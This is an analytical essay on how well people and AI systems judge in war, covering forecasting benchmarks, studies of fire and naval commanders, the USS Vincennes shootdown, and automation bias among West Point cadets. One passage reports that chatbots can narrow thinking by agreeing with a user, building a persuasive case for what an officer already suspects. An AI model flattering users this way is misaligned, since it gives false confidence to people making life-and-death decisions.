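The defence analyst Peter Layton applies a similar argument to whole styles of war in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025). Manoeuvre warfare aims to break enemy commanders' will to resist by surprising them. Positional warfare places forces where the enemy must attack at a disadvantage, then destroys his soldiers and equipment faster than he can replace them. Layton argues that AI can model attrition, because attrition is measurable, but cannot understand or quantify how surprise affects a commander's will. He therefore expects teams of people and machines to drift towards positional warfare, perhaps without noticing.

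Layton cites the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who wrote that surprise "depends on a calculation, far more difficult than in the physical sphere". Layton adds the claim that only people can perform this calculation, but he does not test that claim. The premise that machine analysis needs numbers is also weaker now, because language models can work from an enemy general's speeches and writings.

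Layton suggests that Ukraine's growing use of Delta, a system that combines battlefield information from many sources, may partly explain the shift to positional fighting in 2023. He calls this conceivable but unprovable. Minefields, fortifications and drones are at least as plausible explanations. He also discusses Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. Foot soldiers came to dominate the target lists because they were easier to find than senior commanders, although they mattered less strategically. This is better evidence that a tool can lead an army to focus on targets that are easy to find, but it doesn't show that a human staff under the same pressure would have chosen differently. Researchers could test whether decision-support systems steer staffs away from manoeuvre by giving similar staffs the same campaign to plan, some with a system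 and some without, and counting how many in each group chose manoeuvre.

### Simulating an adversary

James and Brahimi (2025) make the opposite case in *How AI with ‘nurtured consciousness’ could transform warfare*, published by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. They argue that language models may soon simulate an adversary's reasoning in real time, and point out that chatbots already pass false-belief tests like the one about Sally. They think that, with careful constraints and validation, the same ability could help staffs understand how an opponent sees threats and opportunities, and so reduce the risk of unintended escalation.

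James and Brahimi coined the term "nurtured consciousness" for reasoning shaped by culture, history, trauma and identity rather than formal instruction. Their example is a Chinese commander who is cautious in mountains because of China's 1979 war with Vietnam. Most automated models would miss this, but a language model trained on Chinese military memoirs and doctrine might detect it. They make the same argument about jihadist groups, whose violence often has a symbolic purpose that counts of fighters and attacks do not capture.

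This directly answers the claim that machines can use only what someone has quantified. However, the commander is hypothetical, and James and Brahimi report no test in which a model predicted a real adversary's decisions. John James is also a founding partner of a firm that invests in military AI companies. False-belief stories, like Petrov's, are common in published text, so a model that passes the test may still be unable to work out what a secretive general believes. In the Taiwan Strait wargame, the simulated advisers' advice barely changed with their assigned personalities, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a particular mind. That game used older models, though, and newer ones may do better.

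Deception is another difficulty. Memoirs and doctrine contain what an army has chosen to write down, and some of it is written for foreign readers. A government that knew its rivals were training models on its publications could publish material to mislead them.

### The record of human forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades measuring how well experts predict politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. On average, they did little better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Events they had called impossible or nearly so happened about 15 per cent of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain did not happen.

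Later results were more encouraging. In 2011 a US intelligence research agency, IARPA, began a four-year forecasting tournament between university teams. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers and others, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them, put many in teams, and named the top 2 per cent "superforecasters". According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

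People can therefore forecast well, but the evidence comes from forecasters whom researchers selected by their scores and who had time to look things up. A general or minister has usually reached office without anyone scoring his predictions, so the superforecasters' record is not evidence that he forecasts well.

### The record of AI forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that directs it to search for evidence, consider several arguments and give a probability. Researchers often grade these forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

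ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters on this kind of measure. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events.

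The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical extrapolation to compare them with today's systems. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although its research shows that teams do better. It also suspects that models copy market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but its suspicion matters for war, where there are no market prices for questions such as which route a convoy will take tonight.

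*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, found that the system did worse than the consensus of active prediction markets, but that combining the two did better than the consensus alone. The system must therefore have contributed some information that the market lacked, which copying cannot explain.

Each season, the forecasting platform Metaculus gives bot teams and teams of professional forecasters the same new questions and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. This avoids both the old baseline and the risk that bots copy their opponents. In the table, zero means that the bots and professionals did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. The latest figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

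| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically significant win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals have won every season in the table, but the last two margins are small enough to be luck. In the individual rankings, people still held the top four places in summer 2026 and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker bots did not help. Metaculus found that on the 99 shared questions in spring, the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though it warns that the samples are small.

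Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat start-ups with millions in funding. This win is weaker evidence than the professional matches, because the cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Rank in a large field can also mislead. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring cup, but 33rd of the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

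Overall, the evidence puts the best AI forecasters roughly level with the best people on short-range public questions, and presumably well ahead of the average expert. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, now thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than he once believed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), he grants that models lack the tacit knowledge people gain from living about how things tend to go. But he argues that people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long, and that a model can simply do the analysis. For one question, for example, Preseen's system interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

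### How closely these questions resemble military ones

Some of the forecasting questions have military subjects. ForecastBench draws on ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* lists the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz among the topics that AI forecasting companies cover. A cabinet's question about whether a neighbour will invade within three months is much like a tournament question. The checkpoint officer's problem is different, because he has ten seconds and nobody has written the question down. AI forecasters may therefore be more useful to cabinets than to officers at checkpoints. This conflicts somewhat with the common view that people have the advantage in strategy, although a forecast of an invasion would not settle how the cabinet should respond.

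Commanders also need conditional forecasts, such as how a rival would respond if they struck a radar. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The staff are now studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the effect.

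Average scores can also hide the failures that matter most in war. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for a tournament, but a surprise attack deliberately breaks with the status quo. Suppose a system puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent every day for 1,000 days, and the attack comes on the last day. Its Brier score is about 0.001, close to the perfect score of 0, even though it gave no warning. Human forecasters who follow the same advice have the same weakness.

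The largest difference is that the people whose actions are forecast in a tournament hardly ever change course to defeat the forecasters. The US central bank does not set interest rates to prove forecasters wrong, but an enemy may choose a landing beach because the defenders don't expect an attack there. AI forecasting companies now sell a forecast for a few dollars in about ten minutes. If an army relied on one of these services, its enemy could ask the same service the same questions and choose the attack it rated least likely. German commanders in 1944 were predictable too, but the Allies needed codebreakers and double agents to find out what they expected.

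## How well people judge under uncertainty and time pressure

The checkpoint officer has ten seconds to judge a car, far less than the days a forecaster may have to research a question. The legal scholar Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Psychological studies of how experienced people decide in emergencies support only part of that description.

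### Deciding by recognition

People in an emergency don't have time to list every option and score each one on everything that matters. In the 1980s the US Army paid for research on what they do instead. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed experienced fire commanders and proposed the recognition-primed decision model in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*.

The process starts with cues, such as the speed of the car at the checkpoint. The officer uses his experience to match these cues to a familiar type of situation, perhaps a driver who has not noticed the sign. He expects such a driver to brake once he sees a soldier waving, and he knows the usual response is to send a soldier forward to wave. If there is time, the officer imagines carrying out this response, and may realise that the soldier would be standing in the path of the car. He then changes the plan,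 or drops it and considers the next most typical response. Meanwhile he watches whether his expectations hold. If the driver looks straight at the soldier and accelerates, the officer has probably misjudged the type of situation and must reassess.

The officer considers one option at a time and takes the first that seems good enough. Klein and colleagues recorded a rescue that shows the strengths and weaknesses of this method. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, on the metal supports of a sign. The commander thought of the standard harness, imagined turning her over to attach it, and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason. Then he remembered a belt that fastens from behind, which firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. All this took less than a minute. But the belt was made to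 fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler and safer, but the commander thought of it only afterwards.

### Evidence from fires and warships

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. The researchers identified 156 points at which a commander could have chosen differently. The commanders estimated that they had made 122 of these decisions in less than a minute each. Three of the 32 accounts were about the same enormous fire at an oil pumping station, and their results differed from the rest.

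| How the commander chose | All decisions | Without the pumping station | Pumping station only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 127 (81%) | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) |
| Compared options | 18 (12%) | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) |
| Devised a new option | 11 (7%) | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) |

At the pumping station, an oil tank had ruptured in midwinter and the flames rose more than 50 feet. The fire chiefs came from six small towns and had never seen such a fire. They argued for two days and achieved little. One recalled that "our heads were like stone". They contained the fire after a week, largely because they eventually called in consultants who had dealt with such fires before and saw immediately what to do. The chiefs also had more time than usual and decided in groups, which may explain some of the difference in the table. Even so, the case is some evidence against the claim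 that experience equips people for novel situations, since the consultants succeeded because they already knew this kind of fire.

Experience can at least help people notice that something is unfamiliar. In another case, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire at the back. The water had little effect, and the house was getting very hot but strangely quiet. Without knowing why, he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they usually do.

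The interviews have several weaknesses as evidence. Thirteen of the incidents had happened more than a year earlier, and the officers may have remembered them as tidier than they were. Few commanders felt they had made a decision, so the interviewers often had to work out what the alternatives had been, and sometimes suggested them. Klein and colleagues also did not formally test whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. In their favour, they looked first for deliberate comparison of alternatives, and looked for other explanations only when they did not find it. They offered the model as a hypothesis drawn from the interviews. They studied how commanders decided, not how well, and some of the decisions were mistakes.

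Naval officers seem to decide in much the same way. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) studied the officers who use Aegis, a system of linked radars, computers and missiles, to defend a US cruiser against aircraft. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) cites a 1993 analysis by Kaempf, Miller and Wolf of how captains and their tactical officers assessed a situation. In that analysis, 87 per cent of their exchanges of information involved matching events to earlier experience, and another 12 per cent involved building a story to explain what they saw. Later simulator tests, in which researchers analysed what the teams said to each other, agreed with these results, so the evidence does not rest on memory alone.

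When choosing what to do, the officers recognised a suitable tactic from the rules of engagement 94 per cent of the time. This supports the model but adds little to the case for human judgement, because choosing a prescribed response to a recognised type of contact is among the easier parts of war to codify.

### When intuition deserves trust

Klein admired expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting its errors. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about later candidates.

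Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when to trust professionals' intuitions, but mostly did not. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, their 2009 paper, concluded that trustworthy intuition requires two things. First, what a person can observe must be reliably related to what happens next. Second, the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those relationships. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it. People who pick shares do not meet the first, because the price of a share already reflects any public information that would predict its future price.

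People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them. Similarly, a commander who treats every village as hostile could provoke hostility and then take it as evidence that he had judged the villages correctly.

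People cannot tell from their own confidence whether they have met these conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, regardless of its quality, and a baseless hunch can feel the same as a skilled one. Expertise is also narrower than job titles suggest. An intelligence analyst who is good at reading a rival's troop movements may be poor at predicting its policy five years ahead, and may not notice when a question shifts from the first task to the second.

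Simple statistical rules do well where human intuition is weak. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts with such rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, while the other 65 showed no clear difference. The rules also made many mistakes, but they used weak cues that people miss and treated similar cases consistently. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed how much consistency matters by building a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians diagnosed patients. The models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

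### Common and rare decisions in war

Kahneman and Klein say that warfare, like poker, is uncertain but regular enough for skill to improve the odds. They consider long-term political forecasting effectively impossible. War includes decisions of both kinds, which meet the two conditions to very different degrees.

| Decision | Regular cues | Practice and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying an aircraft in a ship's simulator | Yes, within the scenarios the instructors have written | Many repetitions, with the answer minutes later |
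| Judging a car at a checkpoint | Fairly regular until attackers change their methods | Many cars but very few bombs |
| Choosing a plan for a campaign | More regular for supply and terrain than for the enemy's choices | A few plans in a career, and results with many causes |
| Choosing war aims, or whether to fight | Hardly any | Once or twice, with results that may take years |

People can repeat a task many times and still get little practice at recognising a rare threat. Suppose 200 cars a day pass through a checkpoint, and one in 10,000 carries a bomb. An officer on a six-month tour will see about 36,000 cars and three or four bombs. He will become very good at recognising innocent drivers, including the odd ones, but he can hardly learn from experience what a bomber looks like. If the attackers change their methods halfway through his tour, he will see only one or two examples of each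 method.

Armies fill such gaps with exercises. These provide repetition and feedback, but the feedback comes from whoever designed the exercise. An officer who has defeated the same simulated enemy a hundred times has learned how the simulation behaves, and may be overconfident against a real enemy.

The choice of war aims meets the conditions least well, because each choice involves different allies, enemies and stakes. Experience in politics may teach a leader to read colleagues and voters, but those skills are different from choosing war aims.

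Statistical rules also need similar cases and a reliable measure of success. War aims lack both, so it does not follow that machines are better at choosing them. AI models that forecast well on short-range questions may help a cabinet judge what will happen in the next few months, but such forecasting gives neither ministers nor machines practice in choosing war aims.

### Intuition in headquarters

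Commanders rely on intuition even when they have time for formal analysis. For a study published in 2022, Søren Sjøgren of the Royal Danish Defence College interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers about how they plan. NATO's planning procedures call for staff to develop and compare several courses of action, but Sjøgren concluded that commanders make the key decisions by professional judgement, discretion and intuition.

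This resembles what the fire commanders did, but urgency justifies it less. A staff that has days to plan can compare options, and in experiments that Klein and colleagues cite, training people to analyse options improved their decisions when they had enough time. A commander's intuition can probably tell him which options are worth the staff's effort on matters such as how fast a brigade can move. Sjøgren's study can't show whether the commanders' intuitions were any good, because it relies on what they said in interviews about how they decide.

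Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, doubt that such intuitions are as good as defence policy assumes. In War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, they distinguish three meanings of intuition. The first is spiritual access to truth, a claim they dismiss because no test could refute it. The second is gut feeling shaped by evolution, which suited the dangers our ancestors faced but also leads people to think the earth is flat. The third and most plausible is expert intuition, which they judge by the same conditions as Kahneman and Klein. Hill and Gerras argue that wars seldom offer a predictable environment, repeated practice or clear feedback, and that officers who make bad decisions may not live to learn from them.

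Hill and Gerras want the US military to treat the superiority of human intuition as a theory to test, and to invest in AI as if it were false, though they do not claim that machines already judge better. Their case is stronger for rare and complicated decisions than for tactical tasks that soldiers can practise thousands of times. They also argue that an advanced military AI could learn more from its mistakes than a person, since it would survive them more easily. But those mistakes could still kill soldiers and civilians, and the AI would need clear feedback to learn from them, which people often do not get in war.

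Staffs can try to reduce overconfidence without better machines. Kahneman and Klein recommend Klein's "premortem", in which a team that has settled on a plan imagines that the plan has ended in disaster. Each member spends two minutes writing down why, and then the leader reads out a reason first. This makes it acceptable to voice doubts, which people tend to keep to themselves once an organisation has committed to a plan.

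### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas. Military aircraft also used the airport. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the ship's computer records. The records showed an aircraft climbing steadily at a normal speed for an airliner and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending and speeding up as it approached.

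The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The year before, missiles from an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American warship, the USS Stark. Intelligence reports had warned of possible Iranian action around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The ship was already in a gun battle. Then a sailor reported a type of military identification signal that the crew associated with F-14s. The investigators thought his equipment was probably still pointed at the airport and had picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

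From then on, some of the crew treated the aircraft as a fighter. The sailor who coordinated tactical information began calling out falling altitudes, although the system was recording rising ones. The investigators concluded that he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Someone warned that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged the warning. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio challenges, most of them on a military frequency that an airliner would not normally monitor. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat, while he was also directing the gun battle.

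In terms of the recognition-primed model, the crew matched a few cues to a familiar type of situation, an attack by a fighter, and expected the aircraft to behave accordingly. Its steady climb should have made them reconsider, as the quiet of the burning house did for the firefighter. Instead, their expectation seems to have changed what they reported. The display was correct, but everyone who relied on the crew's reports, including Rogers, was reasoning from false information.

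Some later analysts offer a different explanation for the false altitudes. While several ships were sharing their radar pictures, the computers gave the airliner a new track number, and its old number later went to an American aircraft that was descending far away. A sailor who typed in the old number would have seen the American aircraft's altitude, even if he read the display correctly. If this happened, the altitude error had more to do with the system's design than with the crew's expectations. The recordings do not establish what each sailor saw on his screen.

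The Navy investigated itself and found that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had. Critics have disputed parts of its account, including the ship's position, which US officials later admitted had been in Iranian waters. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat, partly because his crew had detected no hostile radar from it. His ship was not in the gun battle, and he had less reason to expect an attack. Two experienced officers reached opposite judgements on much the same evidence, so requiring a human to decide would not by itself have saved the airliner.

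### Stress and lack of sleep

The Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress. Morrison and colleagues report that experienced officers in simulators made many of the mistakes that the Vincennes investigators had described. They confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some formed an early view of a contact and kept it regardless of what they learned later. Time pressure and ambiguous information made such biases worse.

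The equipment of the time made some of these errors easy to make. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, operators had to remember its earlier altitudes. Morrison and colleagues designed a display that showed the trend with an arrow and listed the assumptions behind each threat assessment and the evidence for and against it. Eight expert teams each played two crowded scenarios with an early version of the display and two without it. With the display, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts early on, took more defensive action against imminent threats and spent less time asking one another what was happening. Eight teams is a small sample, but the result suggests that some apparent failures of judgement under stress are partly due to poor access to information.

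Fear also affects the decision to shoot. In 2012 the Dutch psychologist Arne Nieuwenhuys and his colleagues had police officers respond to filmed suspects who either drew a gun or surrendered. In some trials a device could fire small plastic pellets at the officers, and in those trials they were more likely to shoot suspects who were surrendering. The effect could well be larger for soldiers at a checkpoint, because a bomb would kill them and the pellets hurt only a little.

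Many armies expect officers to command after a night without sleep, which can impair hand-eye coordination as much as several drinks. In 1997 Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid kept 40 people awake for 28 hours, and on another occasion gave them alcohol at regular intervals. After 17 hours awake, people did about as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. After 24 hours the equivalent was about 0.10 per cent. The test involved following a target on a screen, which is much simpler than deciding whether to fire on one, so these figures do not measure how much worse a tired officer's judgement is.

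Moderate sleep loss also adds up. Hans Van Dongen and his colleagues reported in 2003 that people who slept six hours a night or less for two weeks performed as badly on some mental tests as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. The people on short sleep were mostly unaware of how impaired they were. This weakens the argument that people know the limits of their own abilities, because an officer who needs to hand over command may feel well enough to keep it.

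### A firefight in Khowst

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a 27-hour firefight in August 2009, when he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. Three platoons had landed on a high ridge in darkness to hunt enemy fighters. Twenty hours into the firefight, they had taken several casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Smoke from a burning ammunition store drifted along the ridge.

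Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Ramos's snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and a bullet wounded one Ranger and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and took responsibility for it.

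Ramos writes that every piece of information he had pointed the same way. Such agreement is persuasive, but its value as evidence depends on whether the reports are independent. Suppose the odds that the distant figures are enemy fighters start at 1 to 4, and that each report is four times as likely if they are enemies as if they are friends. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 64, which raises the probability from 20 per cent to 94 per cent. But if the snipers and machine-gunners took the figures for enemies mainly because the intercepts had led them to expect some, the three reports are worth little more than one, and the probability is only about 50 per cent. On the ridge, the intercepts may have misled the platoon about who was moving in front of it even if they were accurate.

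Ramos thinks an AI system that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still opposes letting a machine make the decision. He argues that in close ground combat, a soldier has to infer people's intentions from their behaviour and surroundings. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos holds that machines only compare patterns and cannot judge such scenes, and that more data and computing power will not change this.

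His experience supports the first part of this lesson better than the second. The decision on the ridge went wrong in the conditions where he considers human judgement indispensable, even though the soldiers were well trained and their leader was experienced. He seems to have lacked reliable information about where other Rangers were, which equipment can supply. That is a good reason to give leaders better tools. But the episode provides no evidence of how a machine would have judged the same reports, so it doesn't support his claim that machines can never do this work.

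Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. The Vincennes shot down an airliner that was flying a published route in structured airspace, even though the ship's sensors had tracked it correctly. People may therefore need help even in settings Ramos considers simple.

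## Whether people still use their judgement when a machine advises them

Armies increasingly provide such help through decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. At the checkpoint, a tablet might draw a box around the car, show "probable threat, 87 per cent" and offer a button to approve fire. If the officer presses it after four seconds, the log will record his name and the time, whether he studied the driver's face and thought about the town or just trusted the number. His approval establishes who is answerable for the shot, but it isn't evidence that he used any of the three abilities.

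### How advice can displace judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can cause errors of commission, such as firing at a harmless car because a tablet marks it as a threat, and errors of omission, such as letting a bomb through because the tablet shows nothing. The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew acted against correct information from the ship's own system.

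Defense One (2026) reports research at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the answers. They relied on the models even when they knew the answers were wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The finding is about users in general, and soldiers could be more careful because their mistakes may kill someone.

Advice can also narrow the options a person considers. A commander who asks a system for three plans, compares them carefully and picks the best has used his judgement on those three, but he never saw a fourth that the system failed to produce. An expert who decides by recognition normally takes his first option from his own experience. If a system supplies that option instead, he may accept it without drawing on that experience. Chatbots can also narrow thinking by agreeing with the user. An officer who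 suspects an ambush, for example, may receive a well-written case that there is one. Defense One cites Princeton research which found that such agreement gives people false confidence in what they already believed.

Over time, people may lose the skill they would need to overrule the machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work that gives operators practice, and leaves them the rare failures that demand the most skill. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues reported some evidence of this from four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from about 28 per cent before its introduction to 22 per cent afterwards. The comparison was observational, so other changes at the centres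 may explain part of the fall.

Armies can also lose skills for reasons unrelated to machines. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites Jack Shanahan, the retired US Air Force general who first led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to targeting. He described targeting as a career field that had withered over two decades while the US military concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to fill targeting posts.

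### When review makes decisions worse

Even an attentive reviewer can make decisions less accurate. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. If the reviewer corrects 50 of the 100 errors but also overturns 54 (6 per cent) of the right recommendations, 896 of the final decisions are right, and accuracy falls from 90 to 89.6 per cent.

More generally, let a be the share of recommendations that are right, c the share of errors the reviewer catches, and w the share of right recommendations he overturns. Review improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers:

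(1 − a) × c > a × w

This rearranges to c / w > a / (1 − a). At 90 per cent accuracy, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. In the example he is only about 8.3 times as likely. The required ratio rises steeply as the system becomes more accurate.

| Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy after the same reviewer | Ratio c / w needed to improve on the system |
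|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.2% | More than 4 |
| 90% | 89.6% | More than 9 |
| 95% | 91.8% | More than 19 |
| 99% | 93.6% | More than 99 |

This reviewer improves a mediocre system but makes a good one worse, though in practice he might behave differently with a better system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who checks less carefully will overturn fewer correct answers, but he will also catch fewer of the errors he is there to catch.

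Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which a commander may not want to do. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to strike, and overturning one means holding fire. Suppose also that a missed attacker counts as one unit of harm and a wrong strike as nine. Without review, the 100 wrong strikes add up to 900 units. With review, 50 wrong strikes and 54 missed attackers add up to 504. Review then reduces the harm, although it lowers accuracy. If the two mistakes are equally bad, review raises the harm from 100 units to 104.

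The reviewer still has to tell good recommendations from bad. If he blocked half of all the strikes at random, 50 wrong strikes and 450 missed attackers would again total 900 units. An army that asks for a human reviewer therefore needs to know how well its reviewers distinguish right advice from wrong.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested this on future officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. Their experiment repeated one that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had run in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In the earlier study, people who knew a little about AI were more likely to trust it too much than those who knew a lot. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are especially prone to overconfidence.

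In May 2025 the researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations to take the survey, and 236 completed it in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some features obscured. In the first five of these rounds, they could still work out the right answer from what they saw. In the last five, one feature could be completely hidden.

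After giving a first answer, participants received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. These three variations made eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and they received no advice.

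| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed it when the adviser was well tested / still in testing | 11.7% / 11.4% | 8.5% / 4.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was an AI / a human | 12.1% / 11.1% | 6.5% / 6.1% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
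| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of the same trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The article's summary statistics give higher overall rates of changing answers, 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for cadets, but the cadets changed their answers less often by either measure. The cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. Neither group treated AI advice very differently from human advice.

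The shares for wrong advice understate the risk of following it, because the AI's advice was right in about half of the trials counted. Kahn and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the easier trials in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. The estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 18.2 per cent for the public (95 per cent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 per cent for cadets (4.4 to 12.1).

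This is a large difference, but its cause is uncertain. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a few practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets were also more often male (72 per cent, against 43 per cent of the public) and answered three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's training explains the result, though they say they cannot prove it. In their model, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence that education in AI does not explain the difference.

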